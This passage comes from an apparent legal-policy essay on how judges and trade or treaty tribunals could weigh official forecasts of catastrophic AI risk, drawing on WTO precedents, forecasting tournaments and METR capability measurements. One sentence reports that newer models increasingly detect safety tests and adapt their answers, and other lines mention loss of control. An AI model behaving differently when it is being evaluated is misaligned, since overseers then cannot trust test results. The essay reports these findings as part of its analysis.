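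It also affects the two sides of an AI dispute differently. A developer that claims a one-in-a-billion risk has to convince the judge that its reasoning is almost certainly sound. The possibility of error matters much less for the ministry's one-in-fifty forecast. If the judge thinks the forecast has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and that the danger would be one in a thousand if it were, her estimate of the risk falls only from 2 percent to about 1.8 percent. But she may well think that a forecast of something unprecedented is more likely than not to be flawed. If she puts the chance of a flaw at 90 percent, her estimate falls to about 0.3 percent, which would be too low to justify the withdrawal if the loss were $50 billion.

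Critics object that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that a falling pencil has no plausible way to end the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two risks cancel out. So a feared harm still needs a plausible mechanism, as the German court required. They also explain how to reduce the chance of error, mainly by having other people repeat the calculations and by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. Judges can check whether officials or developers did either.

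### Interim relief when both sides fear irreversible harm

The size of the feared harm probably matters most in the first weeks of a case, when a judge must decide whether to suspend the restriction before hearing all the evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute about whales and naval sonar, that a challenger must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

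In an AI case, that rule applies to the developer. Its lost sales are usually close to certain, and it often cannot recover them from the government afterwards. The judge considers the feared catastrophe when balancing the hardships and assessing the public interest, and *Winter* set no minimum probability for it there. So a disaster too speculative to win an injunction can still be enough to defeat one. The D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend Anthropic's exclusion in April 2026 came at this stage.

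Richard Posner proposed a formula for these decisions in a 1986 case about hospital supplies. Under it, the judge should grant the injunction if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd. P is the chance that the challenger will eventually win, Hp is the irreparable harm to the challenger if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the other side if the judge wrongly grants it.

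Suppose the developer in the invented case would lose $300 million in the six months before judgment. The ministry's forecast implies about a 1 percent chance of an attack in that time, so if an attack would cause a $50 billion loss, the expected harm is $500 million. The judge compares the developer's loss, multiplied by its chance of winning, with the expected harm, multiplied by its chance of losing. If the developer has a 60 percent chance of winning, the figures are $180 million and $200 million, and she should refuse to suspend the order. If its chance is 70 percent, they are $210 million and $150 million, and she should suspend it. But if an attack would cause a $2 trillion loss, the developer would need a better than 98 percent chance of winning, so the strength of its legal case hardly matters.

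The formula fits a contract dispute better than a catastrophe. It counts the attack only if the ministry turns out to be legally right, yet an attack hurts people just as much if the order was unlawful. But if the judge counts the attack in full, officials can keep an illegal order in force by predicting something terrible. She should probably give the danger some weight even when the developer has a strong case, but only as much as the officials' evidence supports.

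European courts apply a similar test. The applicant must show a plausible case and an urgent need, and the judge then balances the interests. Pfizer asked for the antibiotics ban to be suspended while its lawsuit was pending. The court's president refused in 1999, ruling that public health outweighed the company's financial losses. Financial loss rarely counts as irreparable harm there unless it threatens the company's survival or permanently damages its market position.

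A judge should be slower to suspend a ban on releasing a model's weights than an order withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Nobody can recall released weights after her final judgment, but the developer can switch off a model on its own servers the same day, though an attack in the meantime would still be irreversible. Sunstein compares precautions against irreversible harm to buying an option, because society gives something up now to keep a choice open until it knows more. The option is worth more if officials will soon learn something, for example from a test due in six weeks, and much less if they have no plans to investigate.

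A judge could also suspend only part of the order. She could let hospitals and banks that the developer has already vetted keep using the model, and require the developer to log suspicious requests. She could also hear the whole case within weeks. At the rates in the example, each month of delay costs the developer $50 million if the order stays in force, or exposes the public to an expected loss of about $83 million if it is suspended.

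## How trade and treaty tribunals review claims of danger

A foreign government that objects to an AI restriction can sometimes take the dispute to an international tribunal. Such tribunals have reviewed official claims about hormones in beef, disease on apples and threats to national security. Officials' accountability to voters is a weaker reason for these tribunals to defer, because many of the people who lose from a trade restriction live abroad.

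### How a case gets there and what a tribunal can order

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty on goods, generally forbids governments from banning or rationing exports. The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears disputes about it. A government could use the treaty to challenge limits on AI chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported one such limit in November, an American rule that restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

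The June order against Anthropic's models would be harder to challenge. Using a model through a website is probably a service, and the WTO's agreement on services mainly protects foreign suppliers who want to enter a market. The agreement would be more useful against a country that excluded a foreign model.

Only governments can bring WTO cases, but a company that has invested abroad may be able to bring its own claim under an investment treaty. Huawei did so against Sweden in 2022, after the Swedish regulator excluded its equipment from new 5G networks. When an investor wins, the tribunal usually awards compensation and leaves the restriction in place.

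A WTO panel can only recommend that a government bring its measure into line with the treaty. If the government refuses, the winning country can get permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, but the exporters who lost sales receive no compensation.

A government that loses a WTO case can also prevent the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. WTO members can't adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, has no members because the United States blocks appointments. In the EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), the European Union says members lost guaranteed binding review on December 11, 2019. A proposal from 132 members to fill the vacancies failed for the 102nd time on November 24, 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United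 States* (2026). Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. In February 2026, it appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits to the Appellate Body, Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

### Hormones in beef

WTO members may restrict imports to protect health, but a separate agreement on food safety and animal and plant diseases requires them to base the restriction on a scientific risk assessment. That agreement doesn't cover AI, but its cases are useful because they deal with disputed forecasts of harm.

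The European Community (EC), now part of the EU, banned beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. In the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the Appellate Body rejected both fresh review and total deference. It required a rational relationship between the ban and a risk assessment. Several of its conclusions would help a government that restricts an AI model:

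- The government may rely on another body's assessment.
- It does not have to show that the risk exceeds any minimum size.
- It may count the risk that people will misuse a product.
- It may act in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists.

The EC still lost. Its studies showed that the hormones posed a general risk of cancer, but they did not cover the residues left in meat when farmers used the hormones to promote growth. The EC also warned that the hormones could be misused, but it had not assessed that risk. One scientist advising the panel estimated that treated meat might cause at most one case of breast cancer per million women, but he had not studied the residues himself, and the Appellate Body did not think his estimate was enough.

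An AI restriction could fail in the same way if officials relied on a study showing that language models in general can help hackers. That study would not assess the danger from the specific model they had withdrawn, which has its own safeguards and users.

The EC kept the ban, so from 1999 the United States imposed extra tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. The EC commissioned 17 new studies, changed the legal basis of the ban in 2003 and demanded an end to the retaliation. A second panel ruled against it. In the WTO's *United States* (2008), usually called *Continued Suspension*, the Appellate Body overturned that ruling because the panel had in effect decided which scientists were right. It told panels to take these steps:

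1. Identify the scientific basis for the measure, which may be a minority view.
2. Check that it comes from a respected and qualified source and meets the field's standards for legitimate science.
3. Check that the reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence supports the conclusions.
4. Ask whether the results of the assessment sufficiently warrant the measure.

The panel had also taken advice from two scientists who had helped write the international safety assessments the EC was disputing. In a WTO news report (2008), the EC said a government should not have to confront the same scientists again as the panel's advisers. A panel reviewing claims about AI would find it harder to avoid such advisers, because so few AI experts are independent.

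The Appellate Body didn't decide whether the new ban was lawful, and the two sides settled in 2009 with a larger European quota for hormone-free beef. The Appellate Body's approach is close to reasoned-decision review. *Administrative Law Tools and the Mood of the Appellate Body Decision* (2008) compares it with an American case in which Justice Felix Frankfurter said that a standard of review conveys a "mood" rather than rigid rules. But the Appellate Body's test includes a separate check on the source, which American courts don't usually make. That check could exclude a forecast by an official with no relevant training, though it may be hard to apply to AI forecasting, which has few agreed standards for legitimate work.

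### Apples and very small probabilities

Australia kept out New Zealand apples from 1921 because of fire blight, a bacterial disease that kills fruit trees. In 2006 its experts recommended allowing imports under strict conditions, and New Zealand challenged many of the conditions at the WTO. The case, *Australia – Apples* (2010), is probably the most useful of the three for AI, because the main issue was how officials had estimated the probability of unlikely events.

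The experts had divided the path from a New Zealand orchard to an infected Australian tree into steps and estimated the probability of each. For steps they considered negligible, they used a range from zero to one in a million and treated every value in it as equally likely. The average is therefore one in two million, which means that the event happens 50 times with 100 million apples. The panel found that this method exaggerated the danger, since some of these events would almost certainly never happen.

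Australia argued that the panel should have accepted its experts' intermediate judgments if they fell within the range of respectable scientific opinion. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that experts may use judgment where data are missing but must explain how they reached it, and that a panel may check whether the evidence supports each important step. Australia lost on its risk assessment and admitted New Zealand apples in 2011.

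An official could easily make the same mistake with a popular AI model by using that range for the chance that a single conversation leads to a serious attack. If the model handles 100 million conversations a day, the forecast is 50 attacks a day. A judge could reject that forecast without knowing the true probability, because it comes almost entirely from an arbitrary choice about how to represent "negligible". A developer could make the opposite mistake by assigning a probability of zero to every step it has not tested.

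### Security clauses and who applies them

Treaties often let governments break their ordinary promises in order to protect "essential security interests". The wording determines who decides whether an action is necessary for that purpose. The GATT covers action that a government "considers necessary", while other treaties use only the word "necessary". Lawyers call a clause self-judging if the government invoking it decides whether its conditions are met. In 2003 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms under a treaty that lacked the word "considers". The court decided for itself whether the attacks were necessary, and held that they were not.

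Two investment cases show how much small differences in treaty wording can matter. In 2011 India cancelled a contract that gave the company Devas the use of satellite spectrum, partly because the military wanted it. Devas's Mauritian shareholders sued under a treaty that allowed measures "directed to" protecting essential security interests. Most of the tribunal accepted India's security defence for the 60 percent of the spectrum that India had reserved for military use. Deutsche Telekom, another investor, sued over the same cancellation under a treaty that allowed security restrictions only "to the extent necessary", and its tribunal rejected the defence entirely.

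Article XXI(b) of the GATT allows a government to take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms or military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". For decades governments disagreed about whether a panel could review any part of a government's claim to this exception.

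### Russia's transit bans

A WTO panel first ruled on the question in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). From 2014 Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. Lorries from Ukraine to Kazakhstan had to go through Belarus, and some goods were banned from transit altogether. Russia invoked an emergency that had begun in 2014 and said that a panel could not review its decision. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that no panel could rule on the matter.

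The panel rejected that argument because the list of situations would be pointless if each government could decide for itself whether it was in one. The drafting history supported this reading. In 1947 an American negotiator had warned that a general exception for security "would permit anything under the sun". The panel then applied a different level of review to each part of the clause:

| Question | Who decides |
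|---|---|
| Is there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel, as a question of fact |
| Did the government act during it? | The panel, as a question of fact |
| What are the government's essential security interests? | The government, in good faith |
| Could the measure protect those interests? | The panel, which asks only whether this is at least plausible |
| Is the measure necessary? | The government |

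A government must also describe its security interests, and must give more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict. Russia said very little, presenting the facts as a "hypothetical question" about unrest near a border and confirming them by citing a paragraph in a Ukrainian report. The panel called this "minimally satisfactory" because the United Nations General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict.

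Ukraine argued that Russia was really punishing it for a trade agreement with the European Union. The panel agreed that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to the agreement, but upheld them because it considered the agreement connected to the wider conflict. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds "obvious economic motivations" for the restrictions and questions whether they were plausible security measures. This criticism is fair, because a government in a real conflict could use the test to protect its own industries, as long as it chose measures with some connection to the conflict.

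A measure can still fail the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia cut ties with Qatar in 2017, and people in Saudi Arabia then pirated broadcasts by a Qatari sports channel. In 2020 a panel accepted that stopping Saudi lawyers from working for the channel could plausibly protect the country's security, but it found no connection between that security and the refusal to prosecute the pirates. An AI restriction would probably fail the test only if it were as poorly matched to its stated purpose as that refusal was.

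### Tariffs on steel

In 2018 the United States put tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, arguing that imports were weakening industries it needed for defence. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained. *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal* (Raja, 2022) reports that the same three people sat on all four panels, which ruled against the tariffs in December 2022. The evidence in China's case included a G7 statement urging action on excess steel capacity, but the panel did not find an "emergency in international relations" (WTO, 2022). A summit statement warning of catastrophic AI risk would probably not be enough on its own to establish one either.

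The same month, another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The United States had introduced it after China restricted freedoms in the territory. The panel found that the United States had not shown that the situation was an emergency (WTO, 2022). It said the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity", as quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Again Rejects WTO Ruling on National Security Grounds*.

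The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) answered that the United States would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" (USTR, 2022). The United States kept the tariffs and appealed, which stopped the panels' reports from becoming binding. In *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO* (2023), USTR argued that governments "must anticipate – not react to" threats, and that the panels would let them act only once it was too late.

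That objection matters for AI because the purpose of restricting a dangerous model is to act before a disaster. But the objection is a better argument for defining emergencies more broadly than for abolishing review. A panel could accept that a government may act early and still ask to see the government's evidence.

The United States has since proposed that members formally agree that each government decides for itself. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) includes the US argument that litigation over essential security is "futile" because no government will withdraw a measure it considers vital. Affected countries could instead withdraw trade benefits of similar value. The prospect of losing those benefits might discourage the weakest security claims without requiring anyone to judge them. But a small country can't do much damage by retaliating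 against a large one, and a government with a well-founded fear would lose as much as one that had invented its reasons.

### Japan's research whaling

Governments do sometimes comply. The international whaling convention of 1946 lets a government license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Under a programme that began in 2005, Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks in the Antarctic each year. Australia sued, arguing that the programme was commercial whaling presented as research.

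In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ accepted that Japan's whaling programme could broadly be called scientific research and declined to judge whether the research was worth doing. But it held that whether the killing was for research did not depend on Japan's opinion alone. The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

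The court ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's permits did not qualify as permits for scientific research. Japan had hardly examined whether it could get the information without killing whales, and had not properly explained why it needed about twice as many minke whales as in its previous programme. Its conduct was also hard to reconcile with its plan. It killed no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and only 103 minke whales in one season, yet it did not revise its aims or targets. By then it had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced few scientific results.

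This test is stricter than minimum plausibility but doesn't require a judge to make her own forecast. If a ministry says it withdrew an AI model to gain time to repair weaknesses in hospital software, she can ask how long the repairs should take and whether anyone has started them. If nobody has started after a year, the restriction no longer fits its stated purpose, however serious the original danger was.

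A government that dislikes being reviewed can often leave the treaty. Japan cancelled the programme after the judgment, started a smaller one in 2015, and left the convention in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters.

### Would an AI forecast count as an emergency?

No tribunal has decided whether a forecast of catastrophic AI risk can be an "emergency in international relations". The closest dispute is over the American chip export controls of October 2022. As *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* reported, China began a case against them that December. The United States replied that the controls concerned national security and that the WTO could not review them. The case began with a request for talks and has not produced a ruling on the security exception. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, writes that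 the question has not been explored thoroughly in WTO cases or scholarship.

The wording is a serious obstacle for officials. In *Traffic in Transit* the panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough by themselves. The panel in the WTO's Hong Kong case added that the emergency must directly concern relations between states or other international actors. The French text, which has equal authority, refers to "grave tension internationale". A model that might escape its developer's control, or help a criminal gang, could be extremely dangerous without causing any international tension. A government must also act "in time of" the emergency, so the emergency must already exist when it acts, and a forecast catastrophe has not happened yet.

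Officials can answer that the clause has always covered some preparation. When the Dutch delegate asked in 1947 what "emergency" meant, the American negotiator cited the strict trade controls the United States imposed for its own protection before it entered the Second World War. The panel's definition includes latent conflict for the same reason. But Europe had been at war for two years when the United States joined, so the example supports acting before an existing conflict reaches a country more than acting on a prediction that one will begin.

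A forecast could therefore help justify a restriction if relations between states were already bad enough. Suppose a hostile state's hackers had been attacking hospitals for months, and officials expected a new model to make the attacks far worse. A panel could find that the attacks were an emergency, and officials would then need the forecast only to show that the restriction was plausible. Kim (2025) reads the panels' decisions as limiting the exception to war or a complete break in relations. That seems too narrow for *Traffic in Transit*, which mentions heightened tension, but it is closer to the Hong Kong ruling, where the panel looked for a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations.

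The exception is an odd fit for AI. A defence based on a well-supported forecast of a million deaths could fail because no other state was involved, even though one based on a very weak forecast could succeed during a border war. A state might also defend chip controls under the clause on goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment, which *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* examines. That clause might cover chips for a data centre that serves an army, but it would not cover a restriction based on the fear of an accident.

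A government that fears an AI catastrophe would often do better to rely on the GATT's general exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", which does not require an emergency and has an equivalent for services. In a 2001 case about France's ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body held that a government using this exception may rely in good faith on a minority view held by qualified scientists, much as in the hormones case. It also let France choose how much risk to accept, and upheld the ban because controlled use of asbestos, the alternative, would not have stopped the harm.

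In return, the government would face closer review. The panel would decide whether the restriction was necessary, including whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same protection. It would also check for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. An order that withdrew a dangerous model from everyone could pass fairly easily. If an order blocked only some countries, officials would have to explain why the same model was less dangerous in the others.

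## Whether officials judge extreme AI risk better than others

Most arguments for deferring to an official forecast assume that officials forecast better than anyone else the court could consult. A judge could also hear from AI researchers, biologists, the developer's staff, or professional forecasters with good track records. If officials are no better than these people, their forecast deserves only as much weight as the reasons for it justify, which is also the result under Chesney's test.

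No published study appears to compare officials' forecasts of AI catastrophe with anyone else's. The nearest evidence is about subject experts and trained forecasters, whom officials would probably ask for advice.

### The tournament of 2022

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. The other 80 were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and related subjects. The participants went through four stages of discussion, and FRI rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

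The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' median estimate for human extinction caused by AI was between 3 and 4 percent, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4 percent. Months of argument barely changed either group's estimates. The guide suggests that the two groups weighed the same evidence differently. The experts concentrated on what makes AI unlike earlier technologies, and the superforecasters on how rarely earlier technologies had caused catastrophes.

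An official could therefore get a forecast six times higher, without being dishonest, by asking AI experts instead of superforecasters. A judge who is told only that a ministry "consulted experts" should ask whether they were AI experts or superforecasters.

### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions with events. Both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did:

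| What AI systems achieved | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

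Both groups underestimated how fast AI models would improve, but the experts were less wrong, which gives a judge a modest reason to prefer their forecasts on that question. Both groups also overestimated progress in clean energy. For example, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

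The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that never predicts a catastrophe will score well until one happens, so a good score on such questions is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters.

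The most important result for courts is that accuracy on these questions had close to zero correlation with people's views about long-term risk. An official who correctly predicted last year's test scores has therefore not shown any special ability to predict catastrophes. A judge would have had some reason to trust an estimate of 2 percent for the chance of an AI catastrophe if the best short-term forecasters had all put it near that number. The next large set of answers comes in 2030, too late for any case about today's models.

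Combining forecasts did help, since the median of all participants' predictions was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. So a ministry that reports the median of a varied panel probably has a better forecast than one that relies on a single analyst, and a judge can easily find out which method a ministry used.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

In FRI's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if language models reached several hypothetical abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

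The fivefold increase is an opinion about what would follow from a test result, so it is weaker evidence for a restriction than it sounds. Active Site, a nonprofit, later tested one part of that reasoning. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One randomly chosen group could use only the internet, while the other could also use several language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. About 6.6 percent of the internet-only group completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of the group with AI. If the groups were about equal in size, that is five people against four, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from AI.

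Before the results came out, 77 people predicted them for Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecasts for the success rates were:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the most about laboratory work. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard that work is for a beginner. The comparison is uncertain because it included only 17 virologists, but it is a reason not to assume that the people who know a subject best will also predict best.

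Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. After learning that AI had helped the novices far less than they had expected, 30 of the 65 people who answered again kept their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell only to 0.2 percent.

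That small change may be reasonable, because a real attacker might be a trained biologist and the models in the trial are far weaker than those of late 2026. But it means that even a good experiment on what a model can do leaves most of the disagreement about catastrophe unresolved. The forecasters also overestimated AI here, after the 2022 participants had underestimated it, so a judge can't correct official forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

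### Other sources a court could consult

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel called LEAP. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about AI's role in science. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel began revisiting its earlier questions in 2026. A dated series of forecasts like this is useful in court because the forecasters did not make them to help either side win the case.

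AI systems are another possible source of forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on a test that includes questions from prediction markets. FRI warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was extrapolating from them. Dominus (2026) objected that the test gives forecasters the market price for those questions, and that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price. Forecasters can sensibly copy a good market price when predicting an election, but no comparable price exists for an AI catastrophe.

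Governments have tried to establish a common view of the science. For *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), more than 100 experts reviewed the evidence with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The experts, not the governments, controlled the content. The report describes wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the report's position as "uncertain", with current systems lacking the abilities needed for a full loss of control but improving in relevant areas.

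The report also discusses an "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that acting early may mean acting on weak evidence, while waiting may leave people exposed. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Officials can fairly cite it to show that a danger is plausible, but if they cite it for a particular probability or for the need to withdraw a particular model, they are adding their own judgment.

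### What government testers can do

Officials have a better claim to expertise when they have tested the model themselves. In the United States, the body responsible for this testing is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. One director served for only days in April and the next for a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now filling in.

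CAISSI has also stopped publishing its safety reports, so outside scientists can no longer compare its findings with what happened later. A testing body would normally earn a reputation for accuracy through such comparisons. Two former officials said the administration had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more money and influence.

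Both bodies depend on companies. Scale, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built a new test called DualChem to help agencies judge the risk of models used in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A judge who hears that "government testing" found a danger should therefore ask who wrote the test. A company's involvement is no reason to reject the test, since Scale may know more about building one than a small agency does.

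Testers also need access to a model before its release, and American developers mostly give it voluntarily. Officials have some influence, however. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they had asked for the limited first release of GPT-5.6 so that they could assess the model. The British institute's access to American models has also depended on politics in Washington. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that the US government asked American laboratories to withhold new models from the institute, then dropped the request in October.

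Access doesn't guarantee that testers can share what they find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and works with the British institute, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could have helped competitors, and METR added that much of it was open to several interpretations. If officials relied on an assessment like this, a judge would have to take its conclusions largely on trust unless she could see the removed evidence in private.

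### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR measures a model by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

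*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, because few people can spend several days on a test task while a researcher times them. The set also contains few tasks that require judgment, because those are hard to score. A test also stops distinguishing strong models from stronger ones when they solve almost everything in it, as happened with METR's earlier set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that one model's estimated horizon in March was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

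Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March she thought this was much too low. But the March measurement was so imprecise that the true horizon could have been far above or far below 24 hours. If a specialist can't easily tell whether her forecast of a measured quantity is on track, officials will have even more trouble learning from their forecasts of catastrophe.

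METR's estimate of how fast models' time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that varying the treatment of human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make a horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. An official can therefore say with some confidence that models are improving fast, but with less confidence that one model is above a fixed line and another is below it. An order against a single model often depends on that second claim.

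Results also depend on which tasks testers use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from real tasks inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic score. Breaking into a network may be closer to METR's tasks than to office work, because the attacker knows at once whether the attempt has worked. A judge could reasonably ask officials which kind of task their evidence covers and why they think it resembles the feared attack.

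Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page reported in December that OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. This mainly weakens claims that a model is safe, because a model that behaves well in a test may not do so elsewhere. It is less of a problem for officials who watched a model break into a test network, because the break-in shows that the model was capable of it.

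### From capability to catastrophe

Officials may well have an advantage in measuring a model's capabilities. They can sometimes test a model before its release and can compare its answers with classified knowledge. A judge should give real weight to a government test that competent people ran on the model in question, especially if the developer had a chance to reply.

Nobody has shown that officials have a similar advantage in estimating the chance of catastrophe. In the invented case, testers could establish that the model broke into a copy of a hospital network in 40 of 100 attempts. To conclude that there is a one-in-fifty chance of a payment system being shut down, officials would also have to estimate how many criminals would try, whether defenders would notice, and what the criminals could do with another model. Intelligence agencies may know something about the criminals, but no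 published record shows that they or anyone else can combine these estimates into an accurate probability of an event that has never happened.

### What an official warning adds

A simple calculation shows how much depends on a warning system's record. Suppose that 1 percent of models would cause a serious disaster if nobody restricted them, and that officials' tests catch 90 percent of these. The tests also give false alarms for some share f of the safe models. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is dangerous, given a warning, is:

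P(danger | warning) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + f × 0.99)

Out of 10,000 models, 100 would be dangerous and 9,900 safe. The results for two false-alarm rates are:

| | False alarms in 10% of safe cases | False alarms in 30% of safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with a warning | 90 | 90 |
| Safe models with a warning | 990 | 2,970 |
| Chance that a model with a warning is dangerous | about 8% | about 3% |

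The earlier example of a $1 billion restriction that would prevent a $20 billion loss had an action threshold of 5 percent. At that threshold, the warning justifies the restriction only if the false-alarm rate is below about 17 percent, so a rate of 10 percent would justify it and a rate of 30 percent would not. In both cases, officials could truthfully say that their system catches nine out of ten dangerous models.

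All three inputs are unknown. If the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, a warning meets the threshold when more than about 0.6 percent of models are dangerous to begin with. If the rate is 30 percent, more than about 1.7 percent must be. Those figures differ by a factor of three, while the two groups in the 2022 tournament gave estimates of AI catastrophe that differed by a factor of six. Nobody can measure what share of real dangers the tests catch, because no such catastrophe has happened. If the tests caught only half, a warning with a 10 percent false-alarm rate would raise the probability to 4.8 percent, just below the threshold.

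A judge can learn more about the false-alarm rate than about any other input. If dangerous models are rare, nearly all the models that trigger a warning are safe, so the share of tested models that trigger one is close to the false-alarm rate. An agency that has tested 60 models and issued warnings about 20 probably has a false-alarm rate near one third. It can dispute this by arguing that dangerous models are common, but then it has to defend that claim. An agency that has tested only three models has no useful record.

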